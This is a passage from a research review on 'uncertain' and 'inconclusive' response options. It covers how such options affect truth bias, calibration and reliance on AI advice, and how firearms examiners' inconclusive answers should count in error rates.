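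The differences could also be due to chance. Both were only modestly significant, and the two forced-choice groups also differed from each other, with average biases of 0.35 and 0.16. If we combine the experiments, weighted by number of participants, average bias is 0.23 under forced choice and 0.29 with the option. This is a rough comparison of judgements made at different times, but it gives no reason to expect the option to reduce truth bias generally.

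In a third experiment from the thesis, Street repeated Gilbert's test with invented words and 79 people, 36 of whom could answer "unsure". He expected this option to remove the lean towards "true" for interrupted definitions, but the results were no more encouraging than those of the earlier experiments.

| Average bias | Interrupted | Not interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Without "unsure" | 0.46 | 0.22 |
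| With "unsure" | 0.34 | 0.48 |

The lean towards "true" remained in every condition. For definitions that people had learned without interruption, it was significantly stronger with the option.

Street thinks that this task cannot settle the dispute, because people could also answer that they had never seen a definition. The forced-choice group, who had no "unsure" response, gave this answer for 22% of the interrupted false definitions but only 9% of the interrupted true ones. People may have forgotten the false definitions more often, because learning that a twyrin is not a doctor leaves little to remember. The calculation would then include fewer "false" answers. Some people may also have used "not seen" to express doubt, although Street told them not to, which would have given the forced-choice group an uncertain option.

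These experiments give reason to doubt that a "true" answer indicates belief, but they do not show that an uncertain option makes people less inclined to accept what they hear. The option's effect on the lean towards "true" depends on which verdict people would otherwise have guessed. A smaller lean would not mean that people had recognised particular falsehoods, and students who had read false claims in a story still gave many wrong verdicts when they could answer "Unsure".

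### "How sure?" and "How likely?"

Researchers can also let people express doubt as a percentage, but the wording of the question might affect the answers. People tend to say "I am 80% sure" about their own knowledge and "there is an 80% chance" about events in the world. Zloteanu (2023), in *Uncertain veracity judgments*, tested whether this distinction affects lie detection. He randomly assigned 210 people to answer one of two questions about 20 videos from the same collection, half of which showed someone lying. One group answered "How sure are you this person is telling a lie?" and the other "How likely is it this person is telling a lie?"

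Both groups entered a number from 0 to 100%. Zloteanu counted answers above 50% as "lie", answers below 50% as "truth", and answers of exactly 50% as "unsure", which he scored as incorrect.

| | "How sure" | "How likely" |
|---|---|---|
| Average percentage | 42.9% | 40.5% |
| Accuracy | 51.7% | 48.9% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.40 | 3.33 |
| "Truth" verdicts minus "lie" verdicts | 3.35 | 4.58 |

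None of these differences was significant. A separate measure of bias did show a significantly stronger lean towards "truth" with the "how likely" wording, but the evidence for it was weak in a Bayesian analysis. Equivalence tests clearly showed that the two wordings produced similar confidence, but the results were less consistent for the other measures. Any effect of the wording is probably small.

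Both groups leaned towards "truth", although everyone could enter 50%. They judged about 60% of the truths correctly but only 40% of the lies. Zloteanu did not offer "uncertain" as a separate response or compare people with and without it, so this does not show that the lean remains when people have that option.

The percentages may also hide some doubt. When asked how sure she is that a speaker is lying, a person with no idea might enter 10% to mean that she is not at all sure. Zloteanu's scoring would record this as a "truth" verdict. If many people had done this, the "how sure" group should have leaned more towards "true" than the other group, but if anything it leaned less.

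## Does the option make confidence better calibrated?

An "uncertain" option lets a checker record a verdict she is 55% sure of differently from one she is 95% sure of. But it does not correct misplaced confidence, because people can only report doubts they notice. For example, students who gave wrong verdicts after reading a false claim in a story were often fairly sure of them, even when they could answer "Unsure".

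### How much doubt the label records

The Brier score measures how close a set of probabilities is to the truth, and lower is better. For the three responses, "true" counts as a probability of 1 that the claim is true, "uncertain" as 0.5 and "false" as 0. Each claim's score is the squared difference between that probability and the truth, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A right verdict therefore scores 0, a wrong verdict scores 1 and "uncertain" scores 0.25. The Brier score is the average over all the claims.

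The table applies this to the checker with 100 claims, who has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40 claims, 75% on each of another 40 and 55% on each of the last 20.

| What the checker records | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| A verdict on every claim | 0.21 |
| "Uncertain" for the 20 at 55% | 0.17 |
| "Uncertain" for the 60 at 55% or 75% | 0.17 |
| "Uncertain" for 20 at random | 0.22 |
| A percentage for every claim | 0.14 |

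When she marks the 20 most doubtful claims "uncertain", her 12 wrong verdicts add 12 points and the 20 "uncertain" answers add 5, for a total of 17 points over 100 claims, or 0.17 per claim. If she gives percentages instead, a claim she is 75% sure of has a squared error of 0.0625 when she is right and 0.5625 when she is wrong, or 0.1875 on average. The averages for claims at 95% and 55% are 0.0475 and 0.2475, so her overall score is about 0.14 per claim.

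The label therefore gives about three-fifths of the improvement that percentages would. It doesn't distinguish the claims at 95% from those at 75%, or show which way she leans slightly on the other 20. If she marks claims "uncertain" at random, her score is worse than under forced choice.

These figures treat every verdict as certain, which exaggerates the benefit of the label. Someone who knows that 79% of her forced-choice verdicts are right can treat each one as 79% likely to be right, which gives a score of about 0.166. With the "uncertain" option, 85% of her verdicts are right, and the same adjustment gives 0.152. The gain is smaller, but still about three-fifths of what percentages would add.

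The Brier score also has a built-in penalty for errors, four times the penalty for "uncertain". The break-even confidence is therefore 75%, the same as when a wrong verdict loses 3 points, so it makes no difference to her score whether she answers the 40 claims at 75% or marks them "uncertain".

The checker's beliefs are the same in every row of the table, so her calibration is too. A second checker could give the same verdicts and mark the same 20 claims "uncertain", but feel 99% sure of the 80 verdicts she gives. Only 68 of them are right, so she is badly overconfident. Her record with the three labels would be identical to the first checker's, but percentages would reveal the difference. The second checker's Brier score with percentages would be about 0.167, hardly better than with the labels, so a confidence scale improves the score much more when the confidence is accurate.

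### Calibration among the answers given

People are often overconfident when judging whether statements are true or false. In one survey, 2,024 UK adults judged 30 general-knowledge statements. Their average confidence was 83%, but only 68% of their answers were right. An "uncertain" option might narrow this gap of 15 percentage points, since people could choose it instead of giving answers they doubted.

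The option could also widen the gap between confidence and accuracy among the answers that remain. Suppose one of these people was 92% sure of three-quarters of her answers and right on 72% of those, and was 56% sure of the rest and right on 56%. Her overall figures would match the survey's averages, with a gap of 15 points. If she marked the doubtful quarter "uncertain", the gap would grow to 20 points, because she was well calibrated on the answers she left out.

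No published experiment seems to have fully compared people's calibration on all items with and without the option. Ackerman's first experiment comes closest. Its online groups did not differ significantly in average confidence or in accuracy across all their answers, so the option probably did not change overall overconfidence much. However, two groups can have the same averages while one is much better calibrated at particular levels of confidence.

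The option might improve calibration if it made people think about what they did not know. In the first study in *Known Unknowns*, people listed their thoughts as they answered two-choice trivia questions, then judged the probability that they were right. Those who thought more about missing evidence were less overconfident. Thinking about missing evidence may lower confidence, or more careful people may both think about it more and be less overconfident. Even if thinking about missing evidence does lower confidence, an "uncertain" button does not require people to do so, and those who already feel sure have little reason to consider the button.

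Practice with the option does not seem to be enough either, since Arnold and colleagues' students were still too cautious on their third test. *Conversational pragmatics*, a study of what people report from memory in different social situations, also found that people can change how they report without getting better at judging their own accuracy. The formality of the situation affected confidence only on easy questions and did not affect calibration or discrimination. In every situation, confidence correlated with the decision to report an answer at 0.80 to 0.82. The study varied the social situation but not the option.

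Asking people to rate their confidence may make them use the option less. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, people without AI advice suspended judgement on 17% to 21% of questions when they also had to rate their confidence, compared with 32% to 44% in the experiments without ratings. The researchers did not randomly assign people to give ratings, so other differences between the experiments may explain the gap.

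How researchers ask about confidence can also affect the confidence people state. In a dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, Campbell compared two methods in seven studies. In one, people chose an answer and then said how sure they were of it. In the other, they divided their belief among all the possible answers in a single step. The second method produced higher average confidence in the favourite answer, especially on difficult questions. Researchers comparing forced choice with three responses should therefore ask for confidence the same way in both groups.

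### Lucky guesses

Discrimination is also hard to compare across response formats. Vuorre and Metcalfe (2021), in *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance*, show that lucky guesses make people who know less appear to have poorer discrimination.

They imagine two students who take a test of ten questions with four options each. One knows two of the answers and the other knows six, and both know exactly which answers they know. The first guesses on eight questions and gets two of them right, while the second guesses on four and gets one right. Both are rightly unsure of their lucky guesses, but the analyst sees right answers with low confidence and concludes that their confidence was a poor guide. The gamma correlation, which here compares confidence in right answers with confidence in wrong ones, averages 0.6 for the first student and 0.9 for the second,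 even though their self-knowledge is equally good.

Vuorre and Metcalfe began with six experiments in which school and university students answered mathematics questions with four options. Students who did better on the mathematics also had better discrimination, meaning that their confidence better distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. In simulations, random guessing alone produced a relationship about as strong, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that weaker students are worse at recognizing what they don't know.

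Next, 100 people answered 120 general-knowledge questions online. For each question, the computer randomly chose whether to offer two answers or have them type their own. Discrimination was better for the typed answers, although people presumably knew just as much about both sets of questions. Discrimination was clearly related to performance on the two-option questions, but the relationship was much weaker on the typed ones, where it was significant on only one of three measures.

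True-or-false tasks are especially prone to this problem because half of all blind guesses are right. Suppose a checker knows the truth about 60 claims and guesses on 40, with slightly varying low confidence. Under forced choice, she gets 80 right and 20 wrong, and her gamma correlation is about 0.75. If she instead marked half of the guesses "uncertain", she would have 70 right and 10 wrong, and the correlation among her remaining answers would rise to about 0.86. An analyst might conclude that the option had improved her discrimination, when it had only removed some lucky guesses. If she marked all 40 "uncertain", she would have no wrong answers, and the correlation could not be calculated.

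Guesses can also distort calibration. Someone who knows nothing about a set of true-or-false claims might rate her confidence at 0% and still get half right, so she would appear underconfident by 50 points. A scale from 50% to 100% avoids this, provided people understand that 50% means a guess.

The size of these effects depends on whether people's doubtful answers are random guesses. Critics point out that low-confidence answers are sometimes right less often than chance because people fall for attractive wrong options, as happened in one of Arnold and colleagues' experiments. In Vuorre and Metcalfe's mathematics data, the weakest third of students got 24.6% of the answers they were least sure of right, almost exactly the 25% expected from guessing. The stronger students did better than chance even on the answers they were least sure of, so they were not all guessing blindly.

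### "Likely true" and "likely false"

A scale with a few more steps can record some of what a single "uncertain" option leaves out. *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the “Don’t Know” Response Option*, a paper on tests of autism knowledge, notes that test designers often include "don't know" to discourage random guessing, but that it can hide partial knowledge.

In an online survey in October 2018, researchers randomly assigned 1,530 people in the United States to answer seven science questions on one of two scales. One offered "true", "false" and "don't know". The other let people show which way they leaned, offering "definitely true", "likely true", "likely false", "definitely false" and "don't know". Both scales included "don't know", so the experiment did not test the effect of the "uncertain" option itself.

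People on the longer scale said "don't know" less often to each of the seven statements, usually by two to four percentage points. For "Lasers work by focusing sound waves", which is false, the rate was 32.3% on the shorter scale and 28.3% on the longer one. None of these differences was significant on its own. People averaged 3.85 right answers out of seven on the shorter scale and 3.86 on the longer one.

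Although the totals were similar, people using the longer scale gave more right answers on each of the four true statements and fewer on each of the three false ones. Wrong answers to "All radioactivity is man-made" rose from 19.2% to 26.2%, and wrong answers to "Antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria" rose from 45.4% to 52.3%. Both increases were significant but small, and people using the longer scale also did significantly worse on the three false statements combined. The researchers suggest that "likely true" gave unsure people a comfortable way to guess, and that they tended to guess "true". This would fit people's tendency to answer "truth" in lie detection, but seven statements are too few to show that the pattern holds for claims in general.

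If people answered "don't know" less often and the number of right answers stayed the same, the answers they gave instead must have been mostly wrong. But with groups of this size, the totals are not precise enough to rule out that about half of those answers were right, as expected from blind guessing.

To compare the scales, the researchers counted "likely true" and "definitely true" as the same answer, which overstates the harm from a cautious guess. If "likely" counts as 75%, a wrong "likely true" has a squared error of about 0.56 instead of 1. "Don't know" has a squared error of 0.25, so answering "likely" is better on average only if people's leanings are right more than 62.5% of the time. The comparison does not show whether they were right that often, or whether "likely" answers were right less often than "definite" ones, so it is weak evidence about calibration. It does suggest that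 people use the extra steps partly for guesses they would otherwise not have given.

### Training people's confidence

Researchers have had some success training people's confidence directly. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training also helps people decide when to follow an AI system. Participants read short profiles of people in the United States and predicted whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. They always had to choose one of the two answers, so the studies concern calibration without an "uncertain" option.

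Ma and colleagues measured calibration by sorting a person's answers into bands of confidence and taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. They then averaged the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers, to get an overall calibration error. If someone gives 15 answers with 90% confidence and gets 12 right, the gap in that band is 10 points. If she gives five more answers with 60% confidence and gets three right, the gap in that band is zero, and her overall calibration error is 7.5 points.

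In the second of their three studies, the researchers had 241 people make predictions without AI and randomly assigned them to one of three exercises or to none. In the first exercise, people named features of the profile that favoured the other answer, and the most likely reason they might be wrong. In the second, they could bet up to ten coins on each prediction. In the third, they made 20 practice predictions and learned after each one whether they had been right and whether they had been too sure or not sure enough. They then saw a chart of their confidence against their accuracy.

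People who did any of the exercises made more accurate predictions than those who did none. Considering the opposite answer and getting feedback also improved calibration, but betting did not. Ma and colleagues suggest that the coins were worth too little. The terms of the bet may also explain this, because people won or lost the same number of coins. To maximize their expected payment, they should have bet all ten coins whenever they were more than 50% confident, whether they were 55% or 95% sure.

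People who did no exercise were the worst calibrated, yet they rated their confidence as more appropriate than people who considered the opposite or got feedback did. People's sense of whether their confidence is appropriate therefore seems to be a poor guide to how well calibrated they are.

The third study added AI advice. Of 117 people, 57 first received the feedback training. Everyone then made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, and made a final decision. The AI was right 75% of the time. Trained people were better calibrated and more accurate before and after they saw the advice. They also showed lower under-reliance, meaning they made fewer wrong final decisions when the AI was right. Over-reliance did not change significantly.

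The fall in under-reliance is weaker evidence than it seems, because under-reliance also falls when people's own predictions improve, even if they never follow the AI. For example, someone who ignores the advice but is right on 70% of the profiles that the AI gets right has an under-reliance of 30%. If practice raises her accuracy on those profiles to 78%, her under-reliance falls to 22%. The training included 20 extra profiles with the right answers, so practice may account for much of the observed fall. Ma and colleagues also analysed just the cases where people first disagreed with the AI, which largely avoids this problem, and found no significant difference in final accuracy.

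When they disagreed with the AI, trained people were more likely than untrained people to follow whichever prediction had the higher confidence, their own or the AI's. This helped when the AI's confidence matched whether it was right, but trained people made more errors than untrained ones when the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence.

An AI's stated confidence can also change people's confidence in themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people made 40 income predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. Here too, they had to choose one of two answers. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged about 80%. People's confidence in their own predictions moved towards that level while they worked with the AI, and some of the change remained afterwards. Among people who learned after each prediction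 whether they had been right, confidence in the last stage no longer differed significantly from that in the first.

People's own predictions were right about 64% of the time, and their accuracy did not change significantly between the stages. So someone whose average confidence rose from 70% to 80% would have become more overconfident, while someone whose confidence fell from 90% to 80% would have become less so. Everyone worked with an AI of the same average confidence, so the experiment cannot fully separate the AI's influence from any effect of practice. The evidence for the effect of feedback is stronger, because the researchers assigned feedback at random.

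*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) considers changing people's confidence to improve the joint results of people and AI, which is a different aim from calibration. Lowering a well-calibrated person's confidence might make her accept more correct advice, but she would then underestimate her own judgement, and with an "uncertain" option she might withhold verdicts worth giving.

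How closely people's confidence tracks their accuracy may depend more on whether they choose to consult an AI than on whether they see its advice. In the first study in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), confidence was less closely related to accuracy among people who asked for advice. In the second study, seeing advice did not weaken this relationship. The researchers attribute the difference to people's decisions to rely on the AI, but people who asked for advice may already have been worse at judging their own answers.

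## How should "uncertain" answers count in an error rate?

Firearms examiners tell courts whether a particular gun fired a bullet or cartridge case found at a crime scene. Under *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court ruling, US judges should ordinarily consider a technique's error rate before admitting such evidence. But examiners can also answer "inconclusive", and researchers disagree about whether to count that answer as right, wrong or neither. The same set of answers can give an error rate below 1% or above 35%, depending on how they count it.

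A gun leaves marks on a cartridge case when it fires. To find out whether a suspect's gun fired a case from a crime scene, an examiner fires the gun and compares the new case with the one from the scene under a microscope. She first checks features that all guns of the same design share, such as calibre. If these match, she compares the tiny marks that come from imperfections in the individual gun. She reports an identification (the same gun fired both cases) if the cases agree enough, an elimination (different guns fired them) if they differ enough, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Scurich and Albright (2026) point out in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* that the field has no clear, measurable standard for how much agreement is enough.

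In "black-box" studies of examiners, researchers know which gun fired each item and record the examiners' verdicts but not their reasoning. Examiners in all the studies below could answer "inconclusive", so the results show how scoring that answer differently changes an error rate, but not what the examiners would have said if they had been forced to choose.

### The same answers, scored twice

*Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,811 comparisons by 228 examiners, about eight each. The cartridge cases came from Beretta 92FS and HiPoint C9 pistols. Some cases had no match, so examiners could not succeed just by picking the most similar pair.

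| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 851 | 59 | 1 | 911 |
| Different guns | 5 | 323 | 572 | 900 |

If we count only the definite verdicts, examiners identified 851 of 852 same-gun pairs and eliminated 572 of 577 different-gun pairs, so the true-positive and true-negative rates are both above 99%. If we include the inconclusive answers, examiners identified 851 of 911 same-gun pairs, or 93.4%, and eliminated only 572 of 900 different-gun pairs, or about 63.5%.

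The second rate falls much further because examiners answered "inconclusive" to 36% of the different-gun pairs and only 6.5% of the same-gun pairs. Overall, accuracy among answers given was 99.6% and the correct share of all items was 78.6%, but neither figure shows this difference. On these figures, an innocent suspect whose gun did not fire the cartridge case has less than a 1% chance of a false identification but more than a one-in-three chance of a report that fails to clear him.

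Leaving out the inconclusive answers can also hide how hard a task is. Berettas usually leave fewer marks than HiPoints, so their cartridge cases are harder to compare. Examiners' definite verdicts were almost all correct for both models. But they identified only 87% of all same-gun pairs from Berettas, compared with 99% from HiPoints, because they answered "inconclusive" to more of the Beretta pairs.

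### What "inconclusive" reveals

In this study, an inconclusive answer was evidence that the cartridge cases came from different guns. Guyll and colleagues measure the strength of such evidence with a likelihood ratio, which compares how often examiners give an answer for same-gun pairs and for different-gun pairs. Examiners answered "inconclusive" about 5.5 times as often when the guns were different, so an inconclusive answer multiplies the odds of different guns by about 5.5.

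The figure varied greatly, from 3.2 for Berettas to 55.8 for HiPoints. Suppose a detective thinks there is an 80% chance that a suspect's gun fired a case, so the odds are 4 to 1. An inconclusive answer should lower that chance to about 56% if the gun is a Beretta and about 7% if it is a HiPoint. Prosecutors may nevertheless present inconclusive results as evidence of guilt, according to a 2023 article cited in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025).

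Examiners could also specify the type of inconclusive answer, using a scale from the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE). The next table adds up the results for the two models.

| Type of inconclusive answer | Same gun | Different guns |
|---|---|---|
| Some agreement, but not enough to identify | 38 | 27 |
| Neither agreement nor disagreement | 19 | 86 |
| Disagreement, but not enough to eliminate | 1 | 201 |
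| No further detail | 1 | 9 |

When examiners reported disagreement that was "not enough to eliminate", the guns were different in 201 of 202 cases. If they had called all 202 pairs eliminations, they would have eliminated 86% of the different-gun pairs instead of 64%, and made one more false elimination. But when they reported some agreement, 38 of the 65 pairs came from the same gun, so those answers seem to reflect real doubt.

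Andrew Smith and Gary Wells, psychologists at Iowa State University, also concluded that examiners know more than they report. *Iowa State Researchers Blow Whistle on Forensic Science Method* (Cramer, 2023) describes how they applied a mathematical model to data from the same experiment and found that examiners called 32% of actual mismatches inconclusive, compared with 1% of actual matches. These percentages match only the HiPoint comparisons, where examiners called 145 of 449 mismatches and 3 of 457 matches inconclusive. Smith argues that because examiners are almost perfect when they give a verdict, they must have known that most of the pairs they called inconclusive were mismatches.

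Smith and Wells blame the response scale, which examiners use to judge whether the two cases come from the same source. A mismatch does not quite settle this, because someone may have altered the gun after the crime or the evidence may have degraded. Some examiners may therefore think they should never report an elimination, however different the marks look. Smith and Wells would ask examiners whether and how closely the marks match, and ask separately about alteration and damage. VeriTrail similarly has separate labels for the evidence and the annotator's doubt.

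The counts in the table support Smith and Wells's claim that examiners often recognised a mismatch. The counts are weaker evidence that examiners should have reported an elimination, because a gun may change more between a crime and a test firing than between two shots in a study. The scale is only one possible reason that examiners did not report eliminations. Smith and Wells also suggest that some examiners may not want to hurt the police or prosecutors who employ them, and they cite survey data showing that some laboratories do not allow examiners to report mismatches.

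Whatever the cause, signal detection theory can describe the result without assuming that examiners find mismatches harder to recognise. In *How to make better forensic decisions*, examiners who may answer "inconclusive" need two thresholds of similarity. They identify pairs above the upper threshold, eliminate pairs below the lower one and call everything in between inconclusive. An examiner who demands stronger disagreement before eliminating a pair moves the lower threshold down. She then calls many pairs inconclusive that she would have eliminated before, although she can tell matches from mismatches just as well.

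### Five ways to keep score

An analyst calculating an error rate can leave out inconclusive answers, count them as correct or count them as wrong. Hofmann, VanderPlas and Carriquiry compared these rules in a 2020 study, which CSAFE, a research centre for forensic statistics, has summarised. They proposed treating inconclusive answers as eliminations, since in both cases the examiner has not identified the gun. Luby and Kadane also discuss giving half credit. The table applies each rule to Guyll and colleagues' data.

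| Treatment of "inconclusive" | False-positive rate (different guns) | False-negative rate (same gun) |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Correct | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Half credit | 18.5% | 3.3% |
| Wrong | 36.4% | 6.6% |
| Elimination | 0.6% | 6.6% |

Counting inconclusive answers as correct gives the lowest error rates, and many firearms studies have done this. Maria Cuellar, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, objects that a student who wrote "inconclusive" on an exam would not get the mark, and she calls the practice "crazy" in Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence*. She and her colleagues reviewed 28 validation studies for *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024) and concluded that the flaws were serious enough to make the studies invalid.

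Some researchers reply that the usual calculation does not treat inconclusive answers as correct. The dispute concerned a handwriting study in which examiners wrongly attributed samples by different people to one writer 114 times in 3,713 decisions, or 3.1%. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, wanted to exclude the inconclusive decisions, which would raise the rate to 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) answered in *Reply to Kukucka* that they count inconclusive decisions neither as errors in their false-positive rate nor as correct in their true-negative rate. That answer is fair if readers see both rates. A court that hears only the false-positive rate cannot tell whether examiners ruled out a shared writer for the remaining pairs or gave no verdict on them.

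Leaving out the inconclusive answers also hides how often a technique fails to reach a conclusion. Guyll and colleagues imagine one technique that identifies all 100 of 100 same-gun pairs and another that identifies one and calls the other 99 inconclusive. Both would have a true-positive rate of 100%.

The rule can also give careful examiners a very high error rate. In a 2023 study of bullets, some examiners never eliminated a pair on the basis of individual marks. They wrongly identified only 0.4% of the different-gun pairs and called the rest inconclusive. With the inconclusive answers excluded, only those errors remained, so their false-positive rate was 100%.

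Counting inconclusive answers as wrong avoids rewarding examiners who never commit to an answer, but it makes the term "false positive" misleading. In only five of the 328 errors behind the 36.4% in the table did an examiner link a cartridge case to a gun that had not fired it. The rule also counts examiners as wrong for answering "inconclusive" when a bullet is too damaged for anyone to compare. Cuellar does not claim that the true error rate is as high as 36.4%. Luby and Kadane note that United States guidance on medical tests in effect uses the "correct" and "wrong" rules as lower and upper bounds on the error rate.

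The rules also give examiners different incentives to answer "inconclusive". By the break-even formula, an examiner never loses by choosing it if it scores as much as a correct verdict, and never gains if it scores half as much or nothing. If the analyst leaves out inconclusive answers, an examiner can keep her error rate low by giving verdicts only on the pairs she is surest of.

### Was it the examiner or the item?

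Luby and Kadane would count only some inconclusive answers as failures. They imagine eight examiners who each judge the same four items, and a quarter of all the answers are inconclusive. Those inconclusive answers are due to the examiners if two of them call every item inconclusive and the others never do, but due to the item if all eight call the same one inconclusive and give verdicts on the rest.

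To divide real answers between these causes, they work out what percentage of each examiner's answers were inconclusive, and what percentage of the answers to each item were. They measure how much each set of percentages varies, then calculate

examiner variance / (examiner variance + item variance).

This ratio is 1 when only the examiners differ and 0 when only the items differ. Luby and Kadane calculate what they call a failure rate by counting that share of the inconclusive answers as failures and adding the false verdicts.

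The method was applied to the 2023 bullet study, which had 173 examiners. Among examiners who made at least some eliminations based on individual marks, the examiner variance for different-gun pairs was 0.122 and the item variance was 0.044. Examiner variance was therefore 0.74 of the sum of the two. These examiners wrongly identified 0.8% of the pairs and called 57.5% inconclusive. Their failure rate was 0.8% plus 0.74 times 57.5%, or about 43%.

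Most examiners had seen only 15 or 30 items, and the items differed between examiners. An examiner might therefore have given many inconclusive answers because her bullets were difficult. To account for this, Luby and Kadane also fitted a statistical model that estimates each examiner's tendency to give a verdict and each item's tendency to receive one. This raised the ratio to 0.87 and the failure rate to 51%.

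The results were very different for a 2011 fingerprint study, in which examiners largely agreed about which prints were inconclusive. The model attributed only 20% of the inconclusive answers on different-finger pairs to the examiners. The failure rate was 4.2%. The reported error rate was 0.1%, and it would have been 21% if every inconclusive answer had counted as wrong.

The method is useful for measuring how much examiners disagree, but agreement does not show that an answer was reasonable. If all examiners were equally reluctant to eliminate a certain kind of pair, the calculation would attribute their inconclusive answers to the item. It also becomes unstable when almost every answer is inconclusive, because there is little variation to divide between examiners and items. For the examiners who never made eliminations based on individual marks, the failure rate on different-gun pairs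 was 26% with the simple ratio and 99.5% with the model. Luby and Kadane acknowledge that the simple version can give strange results in extreme cases.

### Following the method

Swofford, Lund and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology argue in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (2024) that no scoring rule can solve the problem. In their view, an inconclusive answer is neither correct nor incorrect, because it makes no claim about where an item came from. They recommend asking how well the method separates same-source pairs from different-source pairs, and whether the examiner followed the method.

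To answer the first question, they would publish all six percentages for a method instead of two error rates. As an example, they invent two methods with the same error rates.

| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| First method, same source | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| First method, different sources | 1% | 40% | 59% |
| Second method, same source | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| Second method, different sources | 1% | 10% | 89% |

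Both methods wrongly identify 1% of different-source pairs and wrongly eliminate 1% of same-source pairs. But under the first method, an inconclusive answer is four times as likely for a different-source pair as for a same-source pair, and the second method reverses this ratio. A juror who knew only the error rates could not tell whether an inconclusive answer was evidence for the same source or for different sources.

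Real studies differ in the same way. In the fingerprint study, examiners failed to reach a verdict 2.2 times as often on same-finger pairs as on different-finger pairs, whereas firearms examiners do so more often on different-gun pairs. Within the bullet study, the meaning of "inconclusive" also depended on who gave the answer. Examiners who never eliminated pairs on individual marks answered "inconclusive" about 6.5 times as often for different-gun pairs as for same-gun pairs, compared with about 2.6 times for the other examiners. An "inconclusive" from the first group was stronger evidence of different guns because that group also gave this answer for all the pairs that others would have eliminated.

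Even a full table may not describe a particular examiner. Swofford and colleagues also want to know how consistently different examiners judge the same items. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners*, Hicklin, Parks and colleagues (2024) advise against summarising their study by its overall rates because the rates varied so much with the circumstances.

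Swofford and colleagues use the second question, whether the examiner followed the method, to decide whether an inconclusive answer is "appropriate". Suppose a method allows an identification only if an examiner finds a certain number of matching features. An examiner who finds fewer should answer "inconclusive". Making an identification would be inappropriate even if it were correct, because tests of the method do not show how reliable verdicts that depart from it are. Answering "inconclusive" after finding enough features is also inappropriate.

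This approach separates questions that a single error rate combines, but it requires a method with clear rules. Swofford and colleagues acknowledge that laboratories without detailed written procedures will struggle to show that their results are reliable. Firearms examiners have no shared threshold for "sufficient agreement", so it is often impossible to tell whether an examiner who answered "inconclusive" followed the method.

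Others have suggested letting a panel of experts, or the majority of examiners, decide when "inconclusive" is the right answer. Guyll and colleagues object that a correct identification could then count as an error, and that the majority may be wrong. For example, in a 2023 test by Collaborative Testing Services, which sells proficiency tests to laboratories, examiners had to say whether the gun that fired a sample bullet had also fired any of four other bullets. It had fired none of them. One of the four came from a different type of gun, and 98% of examiners eliminated it. On the other three, they gave 407 inconclusive answers, 272 eliminations and 161 false identifications.

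The company accepted both "elimination" and "inconclusive" as correct, and it accepted "inconclusive" because that was the most common answer. The false-positive rate on those three bullets was 19%. It would have been 37% if inconclusive answers had been excluded, and 68% if they had counted as wrong. Examiners answered "inconclusive" nearly half the time and still made far more false identifications than those in Guyll and colleagues' study, so a high rate of inconclusive answers does not guarantee reliable verdicts.

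AFTE investigated the errors and heard from several examiners who had made them. One had planned to answer "inconclusive" but believed the laboratory no longer allowed it, so gave the nearest definite verdict. Others had assumed at least one bullet must match. The investigation also found that the bullets differed between test kits. A member of the committee had bought two kits and judged the marks clear enough for a verdict in one but not in the other. Scurich and Albright conclude that pooling the answers makes little sense because the examiners had not all taken the same test. They recommend collecting a confidence rating with every judgement, which would show how far the examiner leaned towards a match or a mismatch.

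### Playing safe in a test

If a test never counts "inconclusive" as an error, examiners can protect their record by choosing it more often than they would in real cases. The test would then understate their error rate in casework. Suppose an examiner makes 4 errors in every 100 real comparisons. In a test of 100 similar comparisons, she answers "inconclusive" more often, including on 3 of the 4 she would otherwise have got wrong. Her measured error rate falls to 1%, although her skill has not changed.

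Some evidence suggests that examiners answer "inconclusive" more often in studies than in real cases. According to Undark, examiners in a 2022 survey called about 20% of their real cases inconclusive, while the rate in some studies has been over 50%. But the items in those studies may have been harder, and the examiners in Guyll and colleagues' study answered "inconclusive" only 21% of the time.

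Since December 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center has tried to test its examiners without their knowledge by slipping mock cases into their normal work. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 of these cases, which produced 570 determinations by June 2021. The laboratory found no unsatisfactory results. However, examiners answered "inconclusive" to 40.3% of the comparisons for which the true answer was an identification or an elimination, partly because some of the evidence was of poor quality. Examiners can evidently give many inconclusive answers even when most of them do not know they are being tested.

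Examiners sometimes recognised a mock case. One noticed that a supposedly recent gun smelled too old. The laboratory gave examiners a gift card for correct suspicions, and those who mistook a real case for a test had to pay the director a dollar. In 2025, Scurich, Albright and members of the Houston laboratory compared the mock cases that examiners had recognised with those they had not. According to Undark, examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they knew they were being tested. If that is a relative increase, a rate of 40%, for example, would rise to about 57%.

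This is more direct evidence than a comparison of studies with casework, because the examiners came from the same laboratory and did similar work. But the comparison relies on very few people, since only 3 of 11 examiners recognised the mock samples, for both bullets and cartridge cases. Those who did were not a random group, so they may have been more cautious than their colleagues anyway. The samples they recognised may also have been unusual in ways that affected the comparison. Peter Stout, who heads the laboratory and worked on the 2025 analysis, told Undark that the results might not apply to the roughly 900 examiners across the country.

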